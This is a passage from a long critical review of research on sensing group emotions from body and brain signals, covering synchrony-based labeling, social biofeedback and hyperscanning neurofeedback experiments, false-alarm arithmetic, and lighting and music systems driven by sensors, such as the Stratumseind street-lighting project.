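*ŷ* = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

Each label *y*ᵢ is 1 for high or −1 for low, and *W*ᵢ is the synchrony between member *i* and the person being labeled. Suppose Anna is watching a film with three friends. Two have high arousal, and their synchrony scores with Anna are 0.2 and 0.3. The third has low arousal and a score of 0.7. The weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the method labels Anna's arousal low, whereas a simple majority vote among her friends would label it high.

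The researchers used two existing sets of recordings. AMIGOS includes 37 people who watched long videos, with four people in each group session, and K-EmoCon contains 16 ten-minute debates between pairs. Outside annotators labeled both sets. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label, and with that of the best models that used only the person's own signals.

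| Recordings | Always guessing the commoner label | Person's own signals | Others' labels, weighted by synchrony | Others' labels, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGOS, arousal | 81.1% | 68.5% | 83.1% | 82.7% |
| AMIGOS, valence | 71.2% | 69.2% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| K-EmoCon, arousal | 80.7% | 70.7% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| K-EmoCon, valence | 91.9% | 93.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

An accuracy of 83% for arousal is only slightly better than always guessing "low", because 81% of the labels were "low". The average of the F1 scores for the two labels is a better measure because it penalizes a program that never finds a moment of high arousal. Always guessing "low" would score about 45% on this measure, and the weighted method scored 72%, so it did pick up real information from the video watchers. In the debates, it scored only 53% for arousal, and for valence it did worse than a model using the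 person's own signals.

Synchrony contributed almost nothing, since a plain average of the other members' labels came within half a percentage point of the weighted method in every row. People watching the same film tend to react alike, so three members' feelings are a good guide to the fourth's, regardless of their heart activity.

The method also needs the other members' labels when it makes its prediction, a limitation that Bota and colleagues point out. This is a severe limitation for a live system, which would need labels for how Anna's friends feel before it could estimate how she feels.

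### From the laboratory to the cinema and the office

To get data from a more natural setting, Bota, Brito and colleagues recorded 191 people at 31 film screenings run by a student cinema club in Lisbon. Participants wore a device that measured skin conductance and pulse. After the film, software picked out 20-second clips from moments when a viewer's skin conductance had risen sharply. The viewer then rewatched each clip and rated their arousal and valence from 1 to 5. The resulting dataset, G-REx, contains 1,031 usable clips.

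Average skin conductance and heart rate did not differ significantly across the five levels of arousal or the five levels of valence. This is a weak test of whether the signals track arousal, because the software had selected only moments of strong skin response, leaving no calm ones for comparison. Still, a simple rule such as "higher skin conductance means a stronger feeling" would have failed on these clips. The researchers expect more complex features and models to do better, but did not report the accuracy of any.

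Equipment also failed often. Of 241 full-length skin conductance recordings, 105 fell below the researchers' quality standard, mostly because the sensor had read zero for long stretches. Electrodes came loose, wireless connections dropped and some devices weren't being worn. A system that interpreted these zeros as calm would be making adjustments based on missing data.

Results from everyday life vary widely. Bota and colleagues describe MOSAIC, a US government programme that tried to detect affect and stress during people's ordinary routines, including work. None of its teams met the programme's targets, and their accuracy was near zero. Singh and colleagues report better results on some real-life data. The best F1 scores were 0.81 for arousal and 0.94 for valence among 88 people who wore a wristband for five days. The best score was 0.62 for both among 15 hospital nurses at work, and 0.41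 for valence among 44 people in a 13-week university study.

These scores come from tests on people the models had not seen in training, which is the right test for a system that has to work on newcomers. They are still too high, because each is the best result from many models and combinations of signals. The researchers also rescaled each person's features using that person's own lowest and highest values, which a new system in a meeting room would not have until it had monitored the person for some time.

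Applying models to a new setting was harder. When Singh and colleagues trained models on all but one of their real-life datasets and tested them on the one left out, the best F1 was 0.49. Surprisingly, models trained on real-life data reached 0.79 on laboratory data. Realistic training data can therefore help, but a model that works in one office may not work in another.

### The dispute over faces

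Researchers have long disputed whether facial movements reveal feelings, so a camera that can tell a smile from a scowl may not be able to determine valence. This dispute reflects a deeper one about what emotions are. *Physiological-based Group Emotion Recognition* (Bota, 2024) reviews the competing theories. Basic emotion theory holds that emotions such as anger and fear each have a characteristic pattern of expression and bodily response. Psychological construction theory holds that people build emotions from more general ingredients, such as arousal and valence, together with context and learned concepts, which would give no reason to expect anger to have a single facial expression.

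In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on six common emotions. They accepted that angry people scowl more often than chance would predict. But angry people often do not scowl, and people also scowl when concentrating or confused. The link between emotion and expression also varies with culture and situation, so they concluded that nobody can confidently infer a feeling from a facial movement alone.

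Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and other researchers replied that six emotions with one standard face each are too crude a test, and that expression carries much more information when studies include more emotions, the voice and the body. In 2021, Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression occurred in similar contexts around the world.

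This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show what a particular face means. The analysis linked expressions to situations, such as weddings and sports, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. A guest who smiles at a wedding may be miserable. A pattern that holds across millions of videos can still produce frequent errors about individuals, and this matters because a closed-loop system acts on a small number of people.

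Some researchers who work with newer models are careful not to equate facial appearance with feeling. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) examines how models that process images and text represent emotions, "without claiming to infer a person's true emotional state from facial appearance". It warns that using such systems for consequential decisions could amplify bias and encourage overconfidence.

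### Other cultures and disabled people

Large AI models that combine text with images or sound have more of the knowledge of context that critics say face-reading lacks, but that knowledge is uneven. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tested models on emotional responses that differ between cultures. The models did better in English and Spanish than in Chinese, Japanese and Swahili, and better on text alone than on items that included images. Models built for many languages were more consistent.

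*ArtECulture* (2026) asked models to predict how people from different cultures would respond to images. Predictions were most accurate for the English-speaking culture whatever the language of the prompt, so translating the instructions would not remove the gap. Extra cultural information and further training both helped. A model that misjudges what people from a culture find sad or funny is likely to misread their feelings in person too, though the benchmark did not test this. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists cultural variation, social bias and individual differences as risks to address.

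Evidence on disabled people is thinner. Singh and colleagues compared results by age and gender but did not analyse culture or health. Errors can be expected because facial paralysis changes how a smile looks, beta blockers slow the heart, and someone with chronic pain may shift in a chair throughout a meeting they are enjoying. A detector could have high average accuracy for a group and still be wrong about the same person every time.

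### False alarms in a class of thirty

Suppose a school uses software to detect distressed pupils. The software flags 80% of the pupils who are distressed (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity). In a class of 30, three pupils are distressed.

On average, the software flags 2.4 of the three distressed pupils and 5.4 of the other 27, so only about 31% of its 7.8 flags are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are nine times as many pupils who are not distressed. For 80% of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 98%. Software that never flagged anybody would classify 90% of the class correctly, compared with the detector's 80%, but it would miss every distressed pupil.

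A closed-loop system measures repeatedly, so it has more chances to be wrong. If each check has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a pupil who is fine, and the errors are unrelated, ten checks in a lesson give that pupil an 89% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, errors would probably recur in the same pupils, so a few would get constant attention and others almost none.

A system that only dims the lights may not need to know which pupils are distressed, just how many. It can then correct for the expected false alarms. If it flags *F* pupils, the estimated number in distress is

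*N̂* = (*F* − 0.2 × 30) / (0.8 − 0.2)

With 7.8 flags, this gives the correct answer of three. But the number of flags varies by chance between checks, and even with unrelated errors the estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.7 pupils. The same class could easily seem to have no distressed pupils at one check and seven at the next. Averaging many checks would make the estimate more stable only if the errors were unrelated. The correction also works only if the two 80% rates hold for this class.

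## Does showing people their shared body or brain signals change how they feel?

Biofeedback shows people their own body signals so that they can learn to change them. For example, a person might watch a line that tracks their heart rate and find that slow breathing lowers it. Social biofeedback shows people one another's signals, or a single signal that software computes from several people's data. An example would be the meeting-room screen that showed a group score and left the five colleagues to decide how to respond.

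Showing people each other's signals avoids part of the problem of inferring emotions, because the software doesn't have to name a feeling. If Ben sees Anna's heart rate jump, he can ask her about it. Experiments with these displays can also test whether sharing signals changes how people feel, which correlations between synchrony and closeness can't establish. Most of these experiments have used pairs rather than larger groups.

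### Shared heartbeats

Moge, Wang and Cho (2022), in *Shared User Interfaces of Physiological Data*, reviewed 64 studies of social biofeedback from 2007 to 2021. The most common uses were games and communication at a distance, such as text messages that carry the sender's heart rate. In 37 studies, all participants supplied a signal. In 23, only one person did while others watched, and four allowed both.

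The displays also differed in whose signals they showed. Among the systems that measured everyone, 14 showed users their own signals next to other people's, 12 showed only other people's, and four showed only a combined measure. A combined measure gives users some privacy, but they can't tell from it whose heart is racing or who might need comforting.

Many participants said the experience was calming or helped them understand the other person. Some tried to soothe a partner whose signals looked agitated. But people also felt alienated when their signals differed too much from someone else's. During exercise, some gave up under the pressure of comparison, and others risked over-exerting themselves. Players in competitive games controlled their bodies to deceive opponents. These themes are the original researchers' interpretations of what participants said and did, so they show what can happen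 but not how often.

The review also includes a small meta-analysis of positive emotions, covering six papers and 204 people. It reports each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The results ranged from 0 to 1.46, too wide a spread for an average to be very informative.

Five of the six studies in the meta-analysis shared heart rate, and none found a statistically significant effect. The sixth shared EEG, breathing or both, and found very large effects of 1.34 to 1.46. But its questionnaire measured social presence, which is how aware people are of each other and how far they feel that their emotions are linked, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that people felt better. Without that study, the meta-analysis offers no reliable evidence that sharing body signals improves mood. It doesn't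 rule out an effect either, because studies with an average of 34 people can easily miss a moderate one.

There is even less evidence on behaviour. Moge and colleagues found one quantitative study of whether social biofeedback makes people more generous, and in that study the biofeedback had no effect on donations to charity.

### Two statues and a bridge

The three kinds of feedback in that sixth study match those of DYNECOM, the virtual reality system with glowing auras and a bridge between partners. *Augmented Virtual Reality Meditation* (Järvelä, Cowley and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the system and reports a test with 39 pairs of friends and acquaintances. Partners sat in the same room but could not see each other. In virtual reality, each had the body of a stone statue on a platform in a forest at dusk, facing the partner's statue across the bridge. They did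 a compassion meditation, trying to direct warm feelings at the other statue.

In DYNECOM, the aura around a statue grew and shrank with each breath, and bars of light ran along the bridge with each exhalation. When the partners breathed at the same pace, the bars met in the middle and flashed.

The software compared the EEG over the left and right sides of the front of the brain. Some researchers treat this difference as a sign of being drawn towards something and link it to empathy. The lights turned from green to pink as this measure rose. The sides of the bridge glowed when both partners' readings were in the same tenth of their own ranges, whether high or low, so they could glow even when both partners felt little empathy.

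Each pair did eight meditations of six and a half minutes. The partner's statue was active in four of them and inactive in the other four. Each set of four included one meditation with no feedback, one with breathing feedback, one with EEG feedback and one with both. The order varied from pair to pair.

Participants reported the most empathy and social presence when the partner's statue was active and both kinds of feedback were on. When the statue was active but there was no feedback, their ratings were about the same as when they meditated alone. Salminen, Järvelä and colleagues (2019), in *Evoking Physiological Synchrony and Empathy Using Social VR with Biofeedback*, report similar results from 72 people. EEG feedback produced more empathy than breathing feedback, and the combination produced the most. However, Konrad, Gerloff and colleagues (2024), in *Interpersonal neural synchrony and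 mental disorders*, list the DYNECOM papers as analyses of one experimental set-up with overlapping data, so the similar results are not a replication.

There is some doubt about the size of the benefit because Järvelä and colleagues ran no significance tests on the ratings and instead compared conditions by checking whether the error bars overlapped. They write in the abstract that every type of shared feedback raised empathy, but in the caption to their chart of empathy scores, they report a difference between shared and solitary meditation only when both types of feedback were on.

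A bigger problem is that the researchers told participants in writing that pink lights meant they were directing a lot of the intended feeling at their partner. When participants who had seen the lights turn pink then rated how warm and tender they had felt, the display had already suggested an answer.

Social presence may also have risen simply because the feedback was almost the only sign that a living person was on the other side of the bridge. The statues barely moved, because technical problems had forced the designers to remove the rise and fall of their chests. Moving lights from a recording might have had the same effect if participants believed they came from the partner, but the experiment didn't test this.

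Järvelä's team tested whether real partners synchronised more than random re-pairings of participants, using skin conductance and heart rate variability. After correction for multiple tests, synchrony exceeded chance in only one condition, solitary meditation without feedback. The researchers suggest that both people were simply getting used to the same uneventful scene, which would make the synchrony a by-product of their shared situation. Breathing feedback at first appeared to align the partners' heart rate variability, but the result was not significant after the correction (*p* = 0.4). Each meditation yielded only 11 values of heart rate variability, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The participants' ratings rose without any clear rise in these two forms of synchrony.

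Synchrony in the EEG measure was more closely related to feelings. Salminen and colleagues found that participants reported more empathy when the partners' EEG measures were more synchronized. This correlation within the experiment doesn't show whether the synchrony produced the empathy.

### Driving a display with two brains

Neurofeedback is biofeedback based on brain signals. To use it with two people, researchers record both brains at the same time, which is called hyperscanning. They then compute inter-brain synchrony, a statistical relation between the two recordings over time.

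Suppose Anna and Ben are wearing sensor caps and watching an animated fish. Software reduces the noise in both signals and compares them. The more closely the signals are related, the faster the fish swims. Anna and Ben want it to speed up, but nobody has told them how. Anna tries humming a tune in her head, and nothing happens. Later they both settle down and follow the movement of the tail, and the fish speeds up. If this happens often enough, they may learn to reproduce that state without being able to describe it. This is operant conditioning, or learning from the consequences of one's actions.

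The comparison usually relies on the timing of rhythms in the two signals. At each moment *t*, the software works out how far Ben's rhythm lags behind Anna's, as an angle *d*(*t*), where 360 degrees is one full cycle. Each angle gives an arrow of length 1 pointing in that direction. The software averages the arrows and takes the length of the result:

*S* = |(1/*N*) Σ e^(i*d*(*t*))|

Here *N* is the number of moments, and *S* is called the phase-locking value. If the lag is 90 degrees at all of four moments, the arrows point the same way and *S* is 1. If the lags are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the arrows cancel and *S* is 0. Lags of 0, 0, 90 and 90 degrees give an *S* of about 0.71. Coherence, another common measure, is similar but gives more weight to moments when the signals are strong. Wavelet transform coherence, the usual choice for fNIRS, measures coherence separately for slow and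 fast rhythms and for different parts of the recording.

As with heart rates, a high score may mean only that both people are responding to the same fish.

*Hybrid Harmony* (Chen, Hendrikse and colleagues, 2021) describes an early free tool for showing two or more people how synchronised their EEG signals are. The software offers six measures of synchrony because researchers do not agree on which is best. By default, it analyses the latest three seconds of data. It can show synchrony as two cartoon heads moving together, or as chords that become more pleasant as synchrony rises.

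The developers checked the measure on 236 pairs who had sat in the Mutual Wave Machine, an art installation that turned inter-brain synchrony into light. Pairs who felt closer tended to have higher synchrony, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.21 in two frequency bands, so closeness accounted for about 7% and 4% of the variation in synchrony. Chen and colleagues point out that these correlations don't show whether the feedback improves anyone's relationship.

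Facial muscles produce electrical signals that contaminate EEG, so two people who burst out laughing together can raise their measured brain synchrony. In a pilot version, the team filtered out these sudden fluctuations, but then participants who reacted with delight to a burst of light lost the light. The team dropped the filter and told participants that movement might explain some of what they saw. That is a reasonable choice for an artwork, but researchers running an experiment need to know whether they are rewarding brain synchrony or muscle movement.

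### When false feedback works too

By the end of 2023, Konrad and colleagues had found only 12 publications on neurofeedback for two or more people, from nine independent datasets. Ten of the publications used EEG. Three datasets each came from a single pair, and most studies had no control condition.

Controls matter in neurofeedback studies because, besides receiving feedback, the two participants sit together, look at the same display, try hard at a shared task and expect something to happen between them. Any of these could raise synchrony or make them feel closer. Sham feedback keeps all of these influences and removes only the link between the display and the participants' brain activity.

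In one of the better-controlled experiments in the review, 25 pairs tried to bring two balls together or make two pendulums swing in step by synchronising their brain activity. The feedback was sometimes real, sometimes exaggerated their success, and sometimes rewarded them for falling out of synchrony. Inter-brain synchrony rose above its resting level in several frequency bands, but it was no higher with real feedback than with altered feedback. Trying to synchronise, or watching the same animation, seems to have been enough to raise it.

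People's beliefs about the feedback can matter too. The largest sample in the review was 784 museum and festival visitors who tried the Mutual Wave Machine. The synchrony between their brain signals increased from the first half of the session to the second only if the researchers had told them that the lights reflected it. With that explanation, synchrony increased even when a computer generated the lights at random. The recordings were noisy, but the result suggests that when a study compares feedback with no feedback, participants' beliefs could explain the difference.

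Sham feedback also has to be convincing. In another study in the review, eight pairs listened to music that a computer generated either from their EEG or from random settings. Synchrony rose only with the real version. But the random version sounded like noise, and participants correctly guessed which group they were in. The real group had better music and more reason to expect success, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the feedback itself.

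### Forty-four pairs and a fish

Francis, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping inter-brain plasticity*, ran a stronger test. They put 98 University of Haifa students, mostly women, into same-sex pairs of strangers. Three pairs dropped out, and the researchers excluded two more because one partner kept arriving late and the atmosphere had become tense. That left 22 pairs with real feedback and 22 with sham feedback.

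The partners sat at an angle to each other, facing one screen that showed a swimming fish. The researchers told them that the fish's speed depended on the joint activity of their brains and asked them to make it swim faster without speaking or using body language, but gave no advice on how to do this. Each pair came for three sessions within a week. Each session had ten two-minute blocks of training, with two minutes of rest at either end while the fish stayed still.

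The fNIRS caps measured blood oxygen in several areas, but only signals from the inferior frontal gyrus controlled the fish. This region, low on the side of the frontal lobe, is involved in imitation and empathy. Every second, software computed the coherence between the two partners' signals over the previous 30 seconds. In the real-feedback group, higher coherence made the fish swim faster. In the sham group, the fish followed a recording of another pair's coherence from the same point in training, so its speed still varied realistically. Participants did not know which group they were in.

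The table shows how far coherence during training differed from its level in the rest period before that session.

| Session | Real feedback | Sham feedback | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | −0.008 | 0.015 | 0.28 |
| 2 | −0.011 | −0.015 | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.026 | −0.012 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

Coherence runs from 0 to 1, so even the difference in the third session is small. The researchers had predicted a gradual rise, but synchrony in the real-feedback group fell slightly before it rose. They suggest that the pairs needed several days of practice, with sleep in between, before the learning showed. That is possible, but a chance result in one of the three sessions would look much the same.

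To test whether the rise in the third session could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the sham group's sessions 5,000 times. A rise as large as the real one appeared in the third session in about 3% of the shuffles. But they chose this test to match the pattern they had already seen. They could have built a different test if the peak had come in the second session, so the 3% understates how easily chance could produce a result like this. A fourth session would have been more informative.

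The researchers also compared 28 combinations of brain regions and found increases in some that had not controlled the fish, mostly between frontal and parietal areas. They take this as further evidence of learning, but it is not independent confirmation because the readings come from the same people in the same sessions.

Synchrony at rest was no different after the last session than before the first, and the groups did not differ. Anything the pairs had learned appeared only while the fish was swimming.

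### Did the pairs feel closer?

Francis and colleagues asked participants to rate their connection from 0 to 10 before the first session and after each of the three sessions. The average rating rose by about 0.46 points per questionnaire with real feedback and 0.18 with sham feedback. The difference between these trends was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings (eta squared = 0.02). The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect an effect twice as large. Small studies that only just detect an effect tend to overestimate it, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

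Results varied across the individual questions. Participants who received real feedback increasingly wanted to get to know their partner and increasingly felt that they could understand them, while the sham group did not change on either question. But the two groups did not differ when asked directly how connected they felt to the other person (*p* = 0.55). They differed most clearly on whether the activity had strengthened their connection. Ratings stayed level with real feedback but fell by 0.67 points per questionnaire with sham feedback, so part of the apparent benefit is disappointment in the sham group.

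The first questionnaire left out two of the six questions, so the later averages cover different items from the first. Some of the rise in both groups may come from this change, which makes the size of the rise hard to interpret. The change can't easily explain the gap between the groups.

The researchers assigned pairs to groups at random, and both groups watched the same kind of fish for the same time with the same instructions, so shared attention to a screen cannot explain the difference. Expectation is unlikely to explain it either, since the two groups gave similar ratings of how well they could control the fish. If the result isn't a fluke, a display that responded to the pair's own brain signals made them feel slightly closer than one that did not.

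Synchrony may not be what brought the partners closer. The moving fish might have rewarded something else they did together, such as sitting still or breathing slowly, with synchrony as a side effect. Francis and colleagues used extra sensors to remove the signal from blood flow in the scalp, which reduces interference from breathing and heartbeat, but they did not ask participants what they had been doing to move the fish. Changes in synchrony between some brain regions were correlated with changes in connectedness, but the researchers tested this only in the real-feedback group, and the correlation does not show that synchrony caused the change.

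A better test of the mechanism would add pairs who receive equally real feedback for something other than synchrony. One group could learn to make the fish swim faster by *lowering* their coherence, and another by changing each partner's brain activity separately. If those pairs also came to feel closer, the benefit would come mainly from succeeding at a joint task rather than from synchrony. The 25-pair experiment included feedback that rewarded desynchronisation, but that feedback didn't produce less synchrony than real feedback, so the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

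### A minute for each reading

Brain signals also reach the display late, because blood flow lags behind brain activity and fNIRS needs a long enough stretch of data to estimate synchrony. In *Investigating short windows of interbrain synchrony*, Kostorz, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how long that stretch must be. They used simulated data and existing recordings of 26 pairs playing rock-paper-scissors and 12 pairs in which a teacher taught a student a song. Nobody in these recordings received feedback.

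The minimum follows from the mathematics of wavelets, the short waves that the software compares with the signal. Near the start and end of a recording, part of the wave hangs over the edge, where there is no data, and the result is unreliable. For the wavelets in this study, the unreliable stretch at each end is

√2 × (6/2π) × *P*

where *P* is the length of one cycle of the rhythm. The slowest rhythm they studied had a cycle of 14 seconds, which gives about 19 seconds at each end. Rounding this up to 20, they discarded 40 seconds of every window, so a window of 50 seconds left only ten usable seconds.

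Synchrony was higher during the tasks than at rest for all windows of 50 to 100 seconds, and longer windows were not consistently better. Kostorz and colleagues therefore recommend windows of about a minute. Their test pooled many windows from all the pairs, so it shows that one-minute windows carry some information on average, but a single reading from one pair could still be badly wrong.

The fish's speed in the Haifa study was based on 30-second windows and rhythms with cycles of up to 30 seconds. By the same formula, any rhythm with a cycle longer than about 11 seconds would have been unreliable throughout the window, so the fish's speed was probably a noisy measure of the pair's synchrony. Noisy feedback should make learning harder, which might help explain why the first two sessions showed no effect, but it doesn't account for the difference between the groups.

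Delay also makes learning by trial difficult. If Anna and Ben find a good state for five seconds, the fish may speed up only after they have moved on to something else, and they may credit the wrong thing. Because each new reading shares 29 of its 30 seconds with the one before, the fish also changes gradually, and no single moment stands out. Kostorz and colleagues recommend alternating about a minute of ordinary interaction with eight seconds of feedback. People could then give each other their full attention and look at the result afterwards.

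On that schedule, a one-hour meeting would produce about 53 readings. That may be enough for a couple or a team who want to reflect on how a conversation is going. But a system that adjusted the lights every few seconds using data from the past minute would keep responding to an argument after it had ended.

EEG is much faster, but faster feedback has not given clearer results. *NeuResonance* (Dinh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 pairs, later excluding one because of noise, while the partners copied each other's hand movements and used strings to stack cups. The pairs received feedback based on the latest three seconds of EEG, as a ring of light projected on their bodies, a chord that went out of tune when synchrony fell, or vibrations at the wrist. The researchers report that sound raised synchrony slightly compared with no feedback (effect size *r* = 0.184) and that light made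 no difference.

These results are hard to rely on because the reported statistics are inconsistent. For vibration, for example, the paper reports a *t* value of −0.986 and a *p* of 0.0499, but that *t* value corresponds to a *p* of about 0.33. The direction of the sound effect is also unclear. If the researchers subtracted the conditions in the same order throughout, the signs of the *t* values imply that synchrony was lower with sound than without feedback.

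The experiment had no sham condition either. Both partners heard the same chord every 1.5 seconds, and the shared sound alone could have aligned their brain activity. Several participants complained that the sound indicated they were out of step when they felt perfectly coordinated. Feedback that contradicts people's own sense of an interaction may disrupt that interaction.

### From two people to a group

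Little of this evidence transfers directly to a meeting or a class. *Reviewing digital collaborative interactions with multimodal hyperscanning through an ever-growing database* (Vorreuther, Brouwer and Vukelić, 2026) covers 45 studies that measured people's brains or bodies during collaboration that had a digital element. Even in this wider field, the typical participants were same-sex pairs of strangers, who lack the histories, ranks and alliances that colleagues have.

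Feedback is also harder to learn from in larger groups, because each person has less influence on it. In a pair, both people contribute to the only score. In a group of five, each member belongs to only four of the ten pairs, so if the fish followed the average of all the pairs, one member's efforts could directly affect at most 40% of the score. The share is 2/*n* for a group of *n* people, which is less than 7% in a class of 30. A pupil who found the right state would see almost no change in the fish unless others found it at the same time.

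Separate scores for every pair would give people more to learn from, and Hybrid Harmony can already compute them. A group of four would have six scores in each frequency band. But displaying them all would also let everyone see whose signals differ from the rest. In the studies that Moge and colleagues reviewed, people felt alienated when their signals differed too much from just one other person's.

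## Can light, sound and music controlled by body signals change the mood of a room?

Lamps, loudspeakers and ventilation affect everyone in a room, even people who aren't paying attention, whereas a shared display works only if people look at it and decide to act. That makes them attractive for groups, but a room can improve people's mood even if the sensor readings play no part in the improvement.

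The dimming lamps in the meeting room can illustrate three levels of evidence. At the timer level, dim light calms people even when a clock controls it. At the one-person level, the light calms a person more when their own signals control it than when a clock does. At the group level, it calms the group more when several people's signals control it than when a clock does. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, controlling music with sensors may work better than a timer for one listener but fail for five who want different music.

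### The same stimuli without the link

Suppose a company tests the lamps and asks people after each meeting how calm they felt, from 0 to 10. The average is 5.0 under constant light and 6.0 when wristbands control the lamps. The light was also dimmer in the wristband meetings, and the difference may be due to that rather than to the sensors.

The company therefore needs a third set of meetings, in which the lamps replay the changes recorded in an earlier, wristband-controlled meeting. People get the same light in the same amounts, but the changes have nothing to do with their current signals. If the average there is 5.8, the full point splits into two parts:

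6.0 − 5.0 = (5.8 − 5.0) + (6.0 − 5.8)

The light accounts for 0.8 of the benefit and the link to the sensors for 0.2, so light on a timer could have produced most of it. This control, with the light not linked to the sensors, serves the same purpose as sham feedback.

The constant-light meetings are still necessary because badly timed changes in the replay can irritate people. Suppose the replay scored 4.5 for calm, and the linked version and constant light both scored 5.0. Without the constant-light score, the link would appear to help, although the group would have been just as calm with the lamps left alone. Neither the participants nor anyone rating them should know which version is running.

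Such a trial must also be large. People in a meeting affect one another, so each meeting counts as one observation. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations takes about 16/*d*² observations in each condition, which is 64 meetings for half a standard deviation and 400 for a fifth.

None of the studies of adaptive rooms, lighting and music systems from Nottingham, Eindhoven, New York and MIT has tested whether stimuli controlled by a group's body signals affect mood differently from stimuli that are not linked to those signals.

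The nearest attempts were the Mutual Wave Machine's random lights, the music generated from pairs' EEG and the replayed feedback in the Haifa experiment. All three attempts used pairs and measured brain synchrony or closeness rather than mood.

### Light

Light could affect a group by changing people's alertness. Zhao and colleagues note that it can increase alertness and suppress melatonin, a hormone that helps set the body's daily rhythm. On a scale weighted for the receptors involved, about 10 lux at the eye has no measurable effect on alertness, while almost 100 lux does.

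Dimmer light could still work psychologically. *Eindhoven De-escalate project wins national safety prize*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, lists several possible ways: light can direct attention, create atmosphere, provide social cues and make people more aware of their own behaviour. The crowd's behaviour may take much longer to change than the lighting, which changes almost instantly.

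The best-known attempt to defuse aggression with changing light began in the 2010s on Stratumseind, a street of pubs in Eindhoven. Security Delta's *Stratumseind* describes a 300-metre street with 15,000 young visitors every weekend and about 800 security incidents a year. Eindhoven University of Technology's *DE-ESCALATE* names a psychiatric care facility as the project's other test site.

Philips set out to fit the street's 25 lamps with bulbs whose colour could be controlled, according to Stuff's *This party street in The Netherlands is turning nights out into a live light experiment*. The lamps would also brighten from 5 to 20 lux during an incident. Even 20 lux is probably too dim to affect alertness much, so any benefit would have to come from the psychological routes. The street had many of the sensors that a closed loop would need. CLICKNL's *Case City Lab Eindhoven* mentions smart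 lampposts, cameras and microphones, as well as experiments with scent and light.

Incident counts would have been a poor test of the lamps. If 800 incidents were spread evenly over the year, an eight-week period would contain about 123. Chance alone could make two such periods differ by about 30, so a 20% reduction could easily go unnoticed. Antal Haans, who led the university's light research there, says in Cursor's *Light psychology in the wild* that laboratory tests of aggression, such as measuring how hard someone hits a punching bag, are unrealistic, but that on a real street it is very hard to attribute behaviour to one stimulus.

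The doctoral researcher Indre Kalinauskaite instead tried to measure the street's atmosphere, spending several nights a week there during two six-month periods. Cursor's *Atmospheric lighting for Stratumseind* reports that visitor questionnaires and counts of specific behaviours did not capture the atmosphere well. A fixed list of subjective questions answered by observers worked better. Their answers were consistent and correctly predicted that most trouble would occur around one in the morning.

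In a follow-up experiment, slightly warmer light improved the observers' ratings. Kalinauskaite, whose thesis was *Atmosphere ON / aggression OFF* (2018), acknowledged that this evidence was not conclusive. The experiment compared colours of light but did not test whether signals from the crowd should control them, so its result is at the timer level.

The ratings are also weak because observers standing in the street see the same light as the crowd, so warm light could make a crowd look friendlier without changing how anyone in it feels. The Eindhoven team was itself studying this kind of effect. *Sound lighting in de publieke ruimte* (Haans, 2015) presents laboratory research on whether the colour of light changes how people interpret social scenes. In one sample description, a couple is sitting cosily on a sofa when something startles the man, and in another, a man is angry and sad because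 a girl has insulted him. Ratings from observers who watched recordings with the colour removed would have been more convincing.

Security Delta now lists the Stratumseind living lab as closed. Cursor's *How lighting shapes our sense of safety* (2026) describes newer Eindhoven work by the researcher Jedon, in which energetic arousal made participants feel safer and tense arousal made them feel less safe. Participants made anxious by frightening sounds wanted more light. A rule that dims the lamps whenever arousal rises could therefore make an anxious group feel worse.

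### Sound and music

Music can influence a group through its rhythm, because people tend to move and breathe with a beat. It reaches everyone at once, and listeners can pick up a steady beat within seconds. Its emotional effect depends more on the listener than its rhythmic effect does, since a song that cheers one person up may annoy another.

*Environmental effects on inter-brain coupling* (2025), a systematic review, looked for studies that changed people's surroundings during a social activity and measured inter-brain synchrony. It found seven, covering music, background noise, distance between people and virtual reality. None tested light or temperature.

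In one of the seven, Chabin and colleagues recorded the EEG of 15 people at a concert. The listeners' brain activity was more synchronised during the music than during a baseline period, and those who sat closer together were more synchronised at moments of high pleasure. In another, Hu and colleagues found that pairs tapped their fingers more closely in time and had higher brain synchrony when they heard a musical metre.

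These results do not show that music improved anyone's mood, because the review selected studies that measured brain synchrony. Synchrony can also rise for unwelcome reasons. In a storytelling experiment by Li and colleagues, loud white noise raised synchrony between speaker and listener in some areas on the right side of the brain, so a system that maximised synchrony in those areas might turn up the noise.

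The review found some risk of bias in all seven studies, partly because of small samples and partly because of shared stimuli. It recommends surrogate data, as well as replays that simulate one partner's behaviour. Its search excluded papers on brain-computer interfaces, so it could have missed closed-loop systems that use brain signals. Givaudan, a maker of fragrances and flavourings, part-funded the review and was involved in the decision to publish it.

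Most music systems driven by body signals are for one listener. *Cyborg synchrony* (Ng, Sargent and Snell, 2025) gives the example of Endel, which adapts sound to heart rate, time of day and location. Brain.fm is open-loop, meaning it tries to influence the listener's state without measuring it.

The artist Snell has also performed "brainwave symphonies" with groups of six to eight people. They wore EEG headbands, and their meditative states triggered notes while he shaped the sound by hand. He had trained the software only on his own brain activity, and nobody analysed the participants' signals. The performances show that several people can control music together, but provide no evidence about the music's effect.

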